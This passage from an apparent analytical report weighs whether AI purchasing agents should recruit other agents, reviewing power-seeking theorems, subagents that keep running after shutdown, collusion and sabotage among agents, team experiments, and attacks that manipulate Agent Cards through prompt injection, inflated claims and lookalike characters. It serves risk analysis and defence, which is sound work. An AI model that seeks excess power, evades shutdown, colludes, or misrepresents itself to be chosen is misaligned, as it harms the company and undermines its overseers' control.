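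*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) answers part of that objection. Instead of optimality, it assumes a much weaker property, that changing some parameter can redirect the decision-maker from one set of outcomes to a larger one. In its simplest example, the parameter is a number from 1 to 6, and the decision-maker takes one option if the number is 1 and the other option otherwise. Following this rule takes little intelligence, yet five of the six settings lead to the second option. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the idea to decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, and to policies learned in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Training is a way of redirecting a model, so trained models are certainly redirectable, but it is still an open question which of the possible settings training produces.

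### Counting goals

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that counting shuffled goals tells us little about any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but he was never likely to end up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, without making him more likely to commit one. Similarly, A's developers trained it to buy parts under company rules rather than choosing its goal at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

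Thorstad uses his other example, Dreamland, to challenge counting outcomes at all. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move among but never leave, while doing something harmless such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffled goals favour entering it. Then either designers can make agents safe simply by offering them Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case the number of states does not predict its choice.

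Directories of agents raise the same problem. A registry with 10,000 customs agents that all produce the same declaration offers 10,000 states but only one useful outcome. The theorem also doesn't account for prices. "Order left open" and "order left open, €40 spent" are different states, and a shuffle may give the second the higher reward, though an actual purchasing agent would almost never prefer it. The number of reachable agents is therefore a poor measure of what recruitment adds, and a company would learn more by asking which new kinds of result its agents could produce.

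Thorstad mainly argues against a stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Deciding which agents may call which others doesn't depend on that claim, because a purchasing agent that hires more help than its task needs, or passes on more access than the help requires, is already a problem for the company.

### Whether an agent would choose to recruit

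Even if recruits are useful to have, acquiring them may not be worthwhile. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and because he would probably fail. Having more options also means more work for A, such as reading cards, comparing offers and checking the work of whichever agent it chooses.

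Gallow tests the convergence thesis by drawing an agent's desires at random and asking which choices they would make rational. He proves that in a single choice between two actions, the desires are equally likely to favour either action. This result does little to weaken the case about recruitment, because it covers only a single choice, and people gather resources and helpers to use in later choices. In sequences of choices, he finds a bias towards actions that leave more choices open. An agent that can take one prize today or choose among several tomorrow will probably wait, since today's prize is unlikely to be better than all the others.

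Gallow warns against reading a bias towards having more choices as a desire for safety or control. The bias can favour Russian roulette over a safe option if surviving brings another choice and the safe option brings none. It may also favour keeping other agents around, since they tend to force more decisions. Gallow finds a separate bias towards actions that leave less to chance, which would count against handing work to an unknown agent whose behaviour is hard to predict. Which bias would prevail depends on the decision.

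Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original argument. He measures an agent's position by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the possibilities in every direction, such an agent will almost certainly choose it, and may give something up or take a risk to get there. Money and computing time come close to doing this, but a customs specialist extends A's possibilities in only one direction.

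Many pairs of options can't be ranked by how much power they give an agent unless we know something about the agent's goal. To adapt Tarsney's proof, suppose an order can end in four ways and A can hire one of two helpers. An inspector can rule out any one ending, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. A fixer can raise the chance of any one ending to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. If A's goal treats three endings as worth 1 and one as worth 0, the inspector guarantees a value of 1, while the fixer gives an expected value of 5/6. If only one ending is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the fixer gives 1/2 and the inspector 1/3.

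Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis has a similar gap, because it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, an action might make it more likely that the company files a declaration on time but less likely that the declaration is correct.

Recruitment can therefore widen what an agent can bring about, sometimes by a lot, but general reasoning about goals does not establish that A will recruit more than its task requires. Tarsney expects that reasoning to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power and relatively uninformative about agents in a world with many competing powers, which is clearly a purchasing agent's situation.

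### Recruits with aims of their own

X is an agent that works for someone else, whereas the argument so far has treated recruits as tools. X can refuse the job, charge for it or report a suspicious request to the company's manager. It can also steer A towards a customs broker that pays X's operator a commission. A can achieve an outcome that depends on X only on terms that X accepts. Bostrom concedes that his examples may need important qualifications when an agent faces others of comparable power, because the strategic considerations are not yet well understood.

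Tarsney explains that whether one person's power reduces another's depends largely on deference. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are so meek that each would go along with any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has less because the others have more. Once people want different things and stop deferring, one person's power comes partly at the expense of another's. A subagent running A's own model with A's instructions is closer to the meek friend, although experiments have found that agents sometimes sabotage or collude with those they work with. Creating copies lets A do more work but gives it no new skills. Recruiting outside agents can give A new skills and access, but those agents also have other loyalties.

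Open discovery weakens the protection that refusals provide. Suppose A, misled by a planted email, asks outside agents to file a false declaration, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. If the approved list has only one customs agent, the request fails nine times out of ten. If A can search for more agents and asks twenty, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Refusals restrain A only if it cannot keep asking other agents, or if someone hears about the first refusal.

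### Abilities of a group

A group of agents may become powerful without any member seeking power. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) raises this possibility for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills and access, none of them general. They might form something like a company, or interact like traders in a market, where prices combine information that no single trader holds. Narrower specialists may be cheaper for some functions, which could encourage this arrangement. The paper observes that most safety methods assume one powerful system.

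The objections to the power theorem do not apply to this argument, because it assumes nothing about what an agent's goals favour. It is still a hypothesis about how general intelligence might arise, and experiments are needed to find out whether teams of present agents outperform their members. But the argument about testing holds at much lower levels of ability. Testing A alone would show that it can't classify goods for customs, and testing X alone would show that it has no access to the company's money. Neither test covers what happens when A works with X and O. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the system, which arises when agents delegate work and combine their abilities.

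The designs differ in how far a company can close that gap. It can test its fixed team of five as a team. With a reviewed registry of 30 agents, A could assemble 4,525 different groups of one, two or three helpers, which is too many to test thoroughly, but the company could test a sample. With open discovery, the company does not know the members in advance, so it can test only the rules for joining.

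*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also finds that earlier surveys of AI risk deal mainly with individual systems. It sorts group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists factors that make them more likely, such as network effects and "emergent agency". It links one case, collusion by pricing algorithms in the German retail petrol market, to selection pressures and emergent agency. A fixed list of participants would not by itself have prevented that collusion, because sellers can respond to one another's prices without calling one another's systems.

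### Whether many agents check one another

The opposing view is that many independent agents are safer than a single system that does everything. If A has to go through X for customs, a bank's agent for payment and a carrier's agent for transport, it can't complete a fraudulent import without all three. One large agent with every skill and every login could do so alone. On this view, a company that forbids recruitment may end up with a more dangerous system, because it has to build all the abilities and permissions into the agents it already has. Omohundro favours a partly similar arrangement, in which systems are built with cooperative goals and also constrained by laws and enforcement, much as human societies restrain people who lack scruples.

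Another possibility is to train agents to keep power low. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies agents whose objective trades task reward against power. It proves that every finite game of the type it considers has an equilibrium, a set of policies in which each agent makes the best such trade-off given what the others do. One version of the problem adds players that, with some probability, turn a colleague's action against the agent, which gives the agent a reason not to depend too heavily on any one colleague. The proof does not show that separately built agents on the open Internet would reach such an equilibrium.

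How much recruited agents add depends largely on whether they are independent. Suppose three agents check payments and each misses one fraud in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same fraud only one time in a thousand. If they run on the same model and fail on the same cases, all three will miss it one time in ten, and the two extra checks add nothing. Agents from different vendors may still share a model, and all of them may read the same text planted by an attacker.

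Dividing authority doesn't require open discovery, either. In the purchasing company, people have already placed O between A and the payment agent. A is restrained because it lacks O's permission and cannot replace O with an agent more likely to agree. An open network of agents provides that kind of check only where someone other than A decides whose agreement A needs.

### Reach, stopping and accountability

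The worry that recruitment makes a system "too powerful" combines at least three concerns, and the five permissions affect them differently. Reach, meaning what the agents can affect, depends mostly on delegated authority. Stopping all the work an agent has started gets harder with every agent it creates or calls. Accountability weakens most when discovery brings in parties that nobody at the company has dealt with.

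Access tokens with narrow permissions limit what recruited agents can do with the company's authority, no matter how many are recruited. Those agents may still have abilities and access of their own, which the company's tokens do not control.

Recruitment can make an AI system harder to stop, because work can continue after the agent that ordered it is gone. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that subagents may be copies of the original agent running on additional machines, and that they "may not get the message" when someone shuts the original down. They could therefore keep running even without the chess robot's reason for resisting being unplugged.

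Suppose A starts three subagents, each of those starts three more, and so on for four generations, for a total of 120. If A orders them to stop, the order passes from parent to child and gets through 99% of the time at each step. On average, about four of the 120 will keep running, most of them in the last generation, which the order takes the most steps to reach. A platform that keeps its own list of every subagent can stop them directly. This works for agents on the company's machines, but X runs on someone else's. The company can ask X to stop and can cancel its token, but it cannot switch X off or see which agents X has recruited. Short-lived tokens help because a forgotten agent loses its access even if nobody remembers to cancel it, but nothing can recall a declaration that X has already filed.

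Accountability can fail even when reach is small and there is nothing left to stop. Suppose X files a single declaration within a second, using a token valid only for that filing, and the tariff code is wrong. Six months later the customs authority fines the company. Everyone involved contributed to the outcome and can blame someone else. A's model chose X based on X's card, a developer let A search for other agents, a manager approved "customs help" without seeing the name of the agent, and X had passed the classification to a subcontractor.

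In a fixed call graph, someone approved agent A's calls to agent X and can explain why. That makes mistakes easier to trace, although a mistake that five approved agents make together can still be hard to trace. A company that permits discovery can recover some of this accountability by recording each delegation and the person on whose behalf it was made, and by naming in advance one person who answers for the whole task. The company's record will not show what happens after the task reaches X unless X's operator has agreed to keep a record too, and the company can get that agreement only from an operator it has identified before the call.

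## Experiments on what teams and recruitment add

Letting agents recruit others makes it harder for a company to stop work and trace mistakes, so recruitment should bring some benefit in return. Groups of agents can outperform a single agent for three reasons, and two of them apply even when a company uses only agents it already knows.

Ten copies of C can read a pile of supplier catalogues faster than one can. This gain comes from more computing in parallel and requires only permission to create subagents. A might also do better if it could decide during the task which agents read catalogues, which compare prices and which check the result. This free assignment of work among known agents is possible on a closed roster, a set of agents that no outsider can join during the task. The remaining gain comes from access to outside agents, such as the customs specialist. This access requires open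 discovery only if nobody at the company has already found and reviewed a suitable agent.

Reports on multi-agent systems often lump together the gains from extra computing, better organisation and recruiting unfamiliar agents. An experiment supports open discovery only if it shows that recruiting unfamiliar agents improves results beyond what the other two achieve.

### Extra workers

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Cohere measured the effect of extra workers on the 200 tasks of ProgramBench. In each task, an agent receives a program it can run but not read, along with its documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests score the new program from 0 to 1. Below, a "point" means 0.01 on this scale.

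A lead agent could start up to five workers, each a fresh copy of a known model that saw only its own assignment. No outside agents could join the team. The researchers varied whether the lead used its workers for planning, writing code, checking, or all three. Planning here mostly meant finding out how the program behaves. The table shows results averaged over three runs for teams running entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the lead waited for its workers before continuing.

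| Arrangement | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, minimal instructions | 0.521 | $0.24 |
| One agent told to plan, write, then check | 0.577 | $0.38 |
| Team, minimal instructions | 0.618 | $1.28 |
| Team, workers only plan | 0.634 | $1.12 |
| Team, workers only write code | 0.596 | $0.78 |
| Team, workers only check | 0.600 | $1.07 |
| Team, workers do all three | 0.631 | $2.29 |

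Teams scored higher, but in the main comparisons they cost three to seven times as much as a single agent with matching instructions. Telling the single agent to work in three stages raised its score by 5.6 points for 14 cents. Giving it workers for all three stages added another 5.4 points for $1.91. In a version where the lead kept working while its workers ran, the team with minimal instructions scored 0.559, below the well-instructed single agent. The lead often acted on partial results or finished before its workers did.

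Samway and colleagues did not match budgets, so a single agent never had $2.29 to spend on a task. Some of the teams' advantage may come from the extra spending. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) did match budgets. It compares 180 configurations and finds that more agents help only on tasks that can be split up. On tasks with many dependent steps and tools, more agents can make results much worse. The purchasing company has both kinds of work. Reading catalogues is easy to split up, but someone has to choose a part before O can order it, and O has to order it before P can pay.

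Raising the worker limit did not reliably improve scores at Cohere either. When the researchers raised it from five to twenty, scores rose or fell by at most 1.6 points across ten settings, and eight of the ten changes were small enough to be due to chance. Cost rose by 5% to 17% in seven of the settings. Leads with full instructions started two or three more workers per task, but mostly used them in place of workers they already had.

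In another test, the researchers set the number of workers themselves, giving a Sol lead 2, 4, 8 or 16 workers running on Luna, a much cheaper model from the same family. Going from two planners to sixteen raised the score by 2.2 points. Adding coders or checkers helped up to four workers, after which the gains levelled off. With sixteen planners, the team came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. These figures come from single runs, so small differences between team sizes mean little.

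Adding planners kept helping because they kept bringing back new information. Each planner ran the mystery program about seven times no matter how many others there were, so the total rose from 15 runs to 109, and the reports to the lead grew from 17,000 characters to 75,000. Adding coders divided the same plan into smaller pieces. The average assignment shrank from 1,400 characters to 400, while the lead made five or six final checks whether it was combining two pieces or sixteen.

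Worker quality also mattered more in some jobs than in others. A Sol lead with Luna planners achieved 47.5% of an all-Sol planning team's gain for 13.9% of the added cost. With Luna coders, the team did worse than Sol alone. A lead can ignore a poor report more easily than it can repair poor code that the finished program depends on. This suggests that a company risks less by asking an unproven recruit for information than by giving it part of the job, although all the workers in this experiment were honest.

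Not every model benefited. Teams of Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily, but they cost about twice as much as a single agent and scored the same or worse. Claude Opus 4.7 seldom delegated unless told to. The advantage of planners also depends on the task leaving something to discover. On Commit0, a smaller test that supplies the file layout and the unit tests, coders were usually the most useful workers. This is weak evidence, because there were only 16 tasks and one run per setting.

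### A thousand agents without the internet

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a far larger closed team. Anthropic asked 1,000 agents to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and finished in 28.7 hours.

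Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete proof of this kind in September. Dozens of agents had written it in 11 days under a researcher's direction. The larger team was about nine times as fast as that group, used a third as many output tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

The team had one lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of the same model. Each worked in its own isolated machine with no internet access. A gateway connected the machines only to the model, a shared code repository and a shared database, so no agent could have recruited an outsider.

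Within that boundary, the agents had a lot of freedom. Anthropic told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, told the helpers to expect work from the lead, and otherwise let them organise themselves. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. A closed roster can therefore be very large, and its members can decide a good deal for themselves.

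The comparison with the 11-day run is limited because the new team had a head start. Anthropic supplied 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way), a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the earlier project had already proved. Those 47 are a tiny share of the 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas in Anthropic's record of that project, but lemmas vary widely in difficulty, and a few hard ones could have saved days. The milestones may have helped even more, since choosing the intermediate steps is a large part of planning a proof. The model had also changed, so nobody can credit the whole speed-up to the size of the team.

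Neither project seems to have been held back by a lack of outside agents. Early attempts at the first proof failed because the agents lost track of what others had done, and they recovered once they moved to a platform that recorded which statements depended on which. Later, when Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out, a problem that separate machines solved.

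A smaller example comes from software engineering. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, and the work cost $20,000. The agents shared one codebase, and again all were copies of a known model.

### Changing who talks to whom

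An organisation can also change the links between its members without changing the members themselves. Changing links at random or adding as many as possible is unlikely to help. When Samway and colleagues let their workers message any running agent, the all-Sol teams did no better, and the all-Luna teams scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower.

Lu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a more selective method in *DyTopo*. Their team for programming tasks had a manager, a developer, a researcher, a tester and a designer. In each round, every agent wrote two short descriptions, one of what it needed and one of what it could offer. Software compared the descriptions' meanings and opened a link wherever an offer was close enough to a need. The developer might ask for a specification in one round and test cases in the next, and would receive messages from different agents each time.

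Team membership stayed closed throughout. The researchers tested four models on four sets of programming and mathematics problems, and DyTopo came first in all 16 combinations, beating the best alternative by 0.9 to 17.1 percentage points. The alternatives were a model answering directly, a single agent, a team with random links, and AgentScope, an existing multi-agent framework. The comparison with random links is the most informative because it shows what a team gains from choosing its links well. DyTopo beat the random-link team by about ten points on average.

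Some of the leads are small. The mathematics tests had 70 problems each, so the largest lead was 12 problems and the smallest lead in mathematics was one. Still, a method that made no difference would be very unlikely to come first all 16 times.

The number of links also affected performance. One model solved 43.6% of competition programming problems when the software accepted even loose matches between needs and offers, 49.8% with a moderately strict rule and 34.5% with the strictest. Irrelevant messages filled the agents' context when there were too many links, and the agents missed useful messages when there were too few.

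DyTopo uses a sort of discovery inside a closed team. The agents find one another through descriptions they write themselves, much as A may find a customs agent through its Agent Card. But the tester and the developer work for the same team, and neither gains by exaggerating. Lu and colleagues warn that misleading descriptions could send messages to the wrong agents. Separate experiments would have to test whether an agent can use such descriptions to choose a good agent from outside its team.

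Changing links can also protect a team from members that turn hostile. In *TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026), six agents answer questions over four rounds. In the third or fourth round, some of them begin to argue plausibly for a wrong answer, without announcing the change. A separate program, trained by rewarding correct final answers, reads what the agents write, chooses the links for each round, and decides how much weight each agent's final answer gets.

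With four hostile agents out of six, this system correctly answered 80.5% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test, compared with 41.0% for the best competing method. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the figures were 64.7% and 53.4%. Part of the advantage comes from the final vote, because the competing methods let every agent take part in the decision. But when only two agents turned hostile, the system correctly answered 61.0% of the medical questions in MedQA, while two competing methods reached about 67%.

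All six agents were on the roster from the start, so the experiment does not test recruitment. It does show the value of letting a system ignore an agent, which is a much smaller permission than letting it find a replacement. If C's reports stopped making sense, A could ignore them without permission to search for a new catalogue reader.

Fan and colleagues also tested larger groups, and one set of results suggests the risk of screening members poorly. The system was trained to exclude bad agents, but its accuracy on MMLU questions still fell as the group grew. With four reliable agents and a limit of three links per agent in each direction, it answered 67.3% of questions correctly in a group of ten, 61.4% in a group of fifteen, and 54.9% in a group of twenty, where sixteen agents were hostile.

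### Hiring from a pool

Two systems go further and choose a team's members to suit the task. *EvoTeam* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed pool of agents and a library of teams it has used before. For a new task, it picks a suitable team or assembles one from the pool, then enlists only the members whose roles the task requires. Afterwards it revises the team, its rules for working together and the skills of individual agents. Every recruit comes from the same internal pool, so outside agents cannot join.

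The researchers tested EvoTeam on web research, programming and operating several applications. A single agent averaged 47.1 points out of 100 across six measures, and an ordinary team averaged 52.1. After learning from a mixture of tasks, EvoTeam averaged 59.6, while Meta-Team, the best alternative trained on the same mixture, averaged 55.6. When each system learned from one kind of task at a time, EvoTeam's lead over Meta-Team shrank to about half a point. The single agent and the ordinary team had no such practice, so comparing EvoTeam with them does not isolate the effect of choosing members.

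Removing parts of the system shows that effect more clearly. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, removing the learned rules for cooperation lowered the score by 10 points. Removing the choice of team as well lowered it by another 6. On LOCA-Bench, where agents operate applications, the losses were 8.75 and 2.5 points. Picking the right members helped on both benchmarks, but learning how to work together helped more.

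*From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to recruitment from outside. Its system, OneManCompany, imitates a business in which a human is the chief executive and agents fill every other role. When the company lacks a skill, a personnel agent searches a market of agents that a community has contributed and reviewed. It ranks the candidates, and the human approves the choice. The market is a reviewed registry, and the human's approval adds a check, although the company's own staff have not reviewed the entries.

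On PRDBench, a set of 50 software projects, OneManCompany succeeded on 84.67%. The best published result for comparison was 69.19%. The personnel agent had recruited an engineer, an architect and a code reviewer at the start of the first project. The main test did not measure the effect of hiring partway through a project.

The 15-point gain is weak evidence about the effect of hiring. OneManCompany ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a Gemini model, while the best comparison ran on Claude 4.5. The system also split projects into smaller tasks and passed on results only after a supervisor had accepted them. Either feature could have raised the score even with a fixed staff. The main results include no run without the recruits and no costs for the competing systems, so readers cannot tell whether a single agent could have done as much for the same $6.91 per project.

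The company's recruits also differ from the customs agent X because each is a package of instructions, tools and settings that the company runs on its own system. Hiring one is more like installing software than sending work to a stranger. The package may contain hostile instructions, but the company can inspect it, keep a copy and switch it off, and no outside operator has to see the task.

Yu and colleagues also describe a procedure for replacing weak agents. The system reviews each agent every three projects, puts it on an improvement plan after three failed reviews in a row, and dismisses it if it fails one more. A bad recruit could therefore stay for 12 projects. The main test does not show whether replacement improves the results.

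### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a closed roster with open discovery on equal budgets. The Cohere teams, the Fermat team, DyTopo, TodyComm and EvoTeam all had closed membership, and OneManCompany hired from a reviewed market with a person's approval. The experiments show that extra computing and good organisation can help, sometimes by a lot, but they don't measure what unknown agents add.

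A useful test would give the same lead agent the same tasks and budget under three conditions, with a fixed roster, a reviewed registry and an open directory. The budget would have to cover searching, reading descriptions and checking unfamiliar agents' work. Some tasks would need a skill that the roster lacks, because otherwise open discovery could only add expense. The proportion of such tasks would largely determine the result, so it should come from a record of real work. If the lead agent gets stuck because it lacks a specialist on one task in 200, even a perfect directory can help with only 0.5% of tasks.

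The researchers would also need to count both losses and completed tasks. If agents using an open directory completed three more orders in a hundred but sent one payment to a thief, a score that counted only completed orders would still rank the open directory first.

### What outside agents could offer

Private data is the best reason to expect a gain. In the Cohere study, planners kept helping because they brought back information that the lead did not have. Copies of C can read any number of public catalogues, but they cannot find out how many valves a supplier has in stock if the supplier doesn't publish the number. The supplier's own agent can look it up, just as a carrier's agent can look up where a shipment is and a bank's agent can check whether a payment has arrived.

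Usually, though, the company already knows who holds such facts. It has a contract with the carrier and an account at the bank, so people can approve their agents in advance and add an arrow for each. Open discovery becomes useful when nobody knows who has the information. If one of 300 unfamiliar distributors has the last matching valve in stock, A has to ask distributors that nobody at the company has reviewed. A can send each one a part number without giving it a login or any authority to spend.

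Rare skills make a somewhat weaker case, because the company can often bring a skill in-house by giving a subagent better instructions or installing a package of the kind that OneManCompany hires. Cao and colleagues found that written know-how transfers well between models. Teams and rules that EvoTeam developed with GPT-5.6 Luna raised another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from 58 to 76 points on GAIA, close to the 80 it reached with teams and rules of its own. Other abilities are harder to copy, such as those that depend on a customs broker's licence, a laboratory's equipment, or a model that a specialist firm trained on records it won't share.

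How often the company needs a skill matters as much as how rare the skill is. Suppose that reviewing an agent costs €500 and reduces the expected loss on each call from €100 to €10. The review pays for itself at the sixth call. The company should review a customs agent that A will use every week, but reviewing an expert in the export rules for antique clocks that A will call once would cost more than it saves. If a narrow token had already cut the expected loss on unreviewed calls to €20, the review would save only €10 per call and need 50 calls to break even. Open discovery therefore looks most attractive for specialists that the company rarely needs, provided the company can keep the possible loss on every call small.

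Outside agents can also take over when a supplier fails. Suppose the company's customs agent is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If A may search for another, the work can continue. But a second approved agent that fails equally often and independently would cut the time without service to about 53 minutes a year, and the company could review it without rushing. Open discovery would then be needed only in the rare cases when every approved agent fails at once. That could happen if they all depend on the same cloud provider, but some of the unapproved agents in the directory will depend on it too.

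## Experiments on choosing an unknown agent

An outside specialist helps A only if A can pick it out from the other agents that advertise the same skill. Usually A has little information about each agent beyond its publisher's description. That makes the choice hard even when every description is honest, and harder when publishers write descriptions to win work.

### Choosing from honest descriptions

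For *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 10,000 agents from OpenAI's GPT Store and two other public marketplaces, and judged them by their results instead of their descriptions. They wrote 2,952 concrete tasks, such as outlining a particular article in *Nature*, and 259 vague ones, such as monitoring and comparing news sources. They ran each concrete task on about twenty promising agents, for a total of 66,740 runs, and used a language model to grade the results. Three people checked 500 of the runs and agreed with the model's pass-or-fail verdict about 97% of the time.

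Search methods then had to find the capable agents from the descriptions alone. On concrete tasks, 37.5% of the agents that the best method ranked highest could do the task. On vague tasks, the best figure was 23.1%. Each vague task stood for about ten concrete ones. The best methods' top twenty results included a capable agent for every one of them only 3.4% of the time.

These figures may be too low, because the researchers left most of the 10,000 agents untested on any given task, and a capable but untested agent presumably counted as a wrong answer. But the test was also easier than real life, because the researchers generated the tasks from the agents' own documentation and dropped any task that no agent could do. On questions from two existing benchmarks, one of expert-level academic questions and one of financial research, the best first choice was right 27% and 24% of the time, respectively.

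Descriptions do carry some information. Wu and colleagues also had models rank the twenty best-performing agents for each task, and scored the top five places on a scale where 100 is the ideal order. On concrete tasks, a random order scored 51 and the best models scored about 65, closing less than a third of the gap between random and ideal.

Trying the agents out first closed very little of the gap. Wu and colleagues had models write short trial questions, put them to the candidate agents and use the answers to re-sort the list for 100 vague tasks. Three of the four ranking models improved, by 0.4% to 1.6%, and GPT-5.2 got 2.7% worse. The paper calls the improvement substantial, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. It also found that trials helped more when the candidates' answers differed, so better questions might help more.

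The results look very different when the descriptions determine which agent is correct. Maldonado Cárdenas, Astudillo and da Fonseca (2026), in *SSR*, generated 1,000 artificial Agent Cards and 250 requests, each of which exactly one card satisfied. When a simple word-matching program first shortlisted up to ten cards, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, chose correctly every time. When the model read the whole catalogue instead, it chose correctly 97.6% of the time with either 500 or 1,000 cards, and with 1,000 it cost 80 times as much as using the shortlist. A second test used ordinary text passages instead of cards. All 200 calls failed when the model had to read 5,000 entries at once, but it answered correctly 88.5% of the time with a shortlist of up to twenty.

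Reading cards is thus fairly easy for a model, and a shortlist makes a large directory manageable. Choosing is still hard because two customs agents with almost the same card may do very different work. *SSR* excludes this problem by design, since its artificial cards are all true and have no agents behind them. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) describes a milder form of the problem inside companies, where tasks go to the wrong agent because cards are vague or overlap, although nobody has lied.

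### Asking the candidates

A might learn more by interviewing the agents. In *AgentHub*, Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) set up eight live agents in four pairs with similar skills and wrote 24 requests that more than one agent could plausibly handle. One request, about crashes that occur only under heavy load, suited one debugging agent better than the others.

| Method | Right agent ranked first | Right agent in top three | Time per request |
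|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the cards | 83.3% | 95.8% | 0.6 seconds |
| Searching, then interviewing | 73.6% | 98.6% | 101 seconds |

With the interviews, the right agent almost always made the top three, but it ranked first for two or three fewer of the 24 requests. Pautsch and colleagues meant the interviews to produce evidence of suitability, not a better ranking, and that evidence might still help a person who makes the final choice. They also noticed agents misrepresenting their abilities in a way that helped the agents get selected, and the researchers plan to test deliberate exaggeration.

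An agent can also be honestly wrong about its own abilities. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models from late 2025 to estimate their chances of solving each of 93 software problems, then compared the estimates with the models' actual results. The models' success rates were all between 75% and 81%, but their average estimates ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 each solved 80.6% of the problems, but Gemini's average estimate was 92.9% and GPT-5.2's was 63.2%.

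Such errors matter if agents compete for work. In a simulated auction, each model bid alone against a maximum price drawn at random between $0 and $1, and a failure cost it $2. A model that expects to succeed with probability p breaks even, leaving computing costs aside, if it charges

2(1 − p)/p dollars.

That is 15 cents at Gemini's average estimate and $1.16 at GPT-5.2's. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions. GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, because its estimates varied enough from task to task to win a few. Gemini also made the largest profit, so the main loss in this simulation came from models that underrated their abilities and bid too high to win work they could do.

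Overconfidence did more harm when the models competed directly. In one run on 50 problems, Gemini won work with bold bids and then did it badly. The group solved 23 problems, compared with 27 when another model assigned the work. That difference may be chance, because the group had solved 29 in an earlier run of the same market. Telling the models about their own past records made their estimates more accurate but barely changed average auction profits.

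The models were also bad at predicting costs. Gemini predicted it would use about 1,800 tokens per problem but used about 56,000. If A asks a customs agent how likely it is to get the code right and what the job will cost, even an honest agent may answer both questions poorly.

### Three ways to manipulate a card

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes ten kinds of attack in which a dishonest publisher manipulates Agent Cards, and groups them into three families.

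Some attacks bias which agent is selected. An attacker can put hidden or visible instructions in an agent's card for the model that reads it, which is prompt injection before any call is made. The attacker can also make the agent look better with superlatives and invented accuracy figures, or add text meant to persuade the program that checks cards to return a favourable verdict.

Others misstate the agent's skills. A fraudulent customs agent might advertise tariff classification but do something else with the documents it receives. It might list skills that look harmless individually but give it dangerous access when A uses them together. Or a card may include skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose, such as handling cryptocurrency payments on a weather agent's card.

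The remaining attacks help a bad card get past checks. The publisher can replace letters with lookalike characters, bury the harmful part in ordinary text, point the card to a deceptive address, or leave out information that a checker needs.

The attacker only has to register a domain and publish a card, and needs no prior contact with A or access to the company's systems. Breaking into an honest provider's website and replacing its card takes more work, but the new card benefits from any trust the company has already placed in that provider. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, two of the six attacks in Li, Chu and colleagues' *A2ASecBench* (2026), a security test for A2A systems, also use Agent Cards to get a bad agent admitted.

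### How much the wording matters

Small changes in an agent's name or description can determine whether a model chooses it. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, copied the card of a flight-booking agent, altered the copy and had GPT-4o and Gemini Pro choose agents for 106 bookings. The models chose the agent with the shorter name 96.7% of the time. When one card repeated the same description three times, they chose that agent in 89.6% of cases and gave the remaining tasks to a general coordinating agent, so the agent with the original card received none. They chose an agent with a positive description over one with a negative description about 98% of the time. When the descriptions were closer in tone, they still chose the more positive one 84% of the time.

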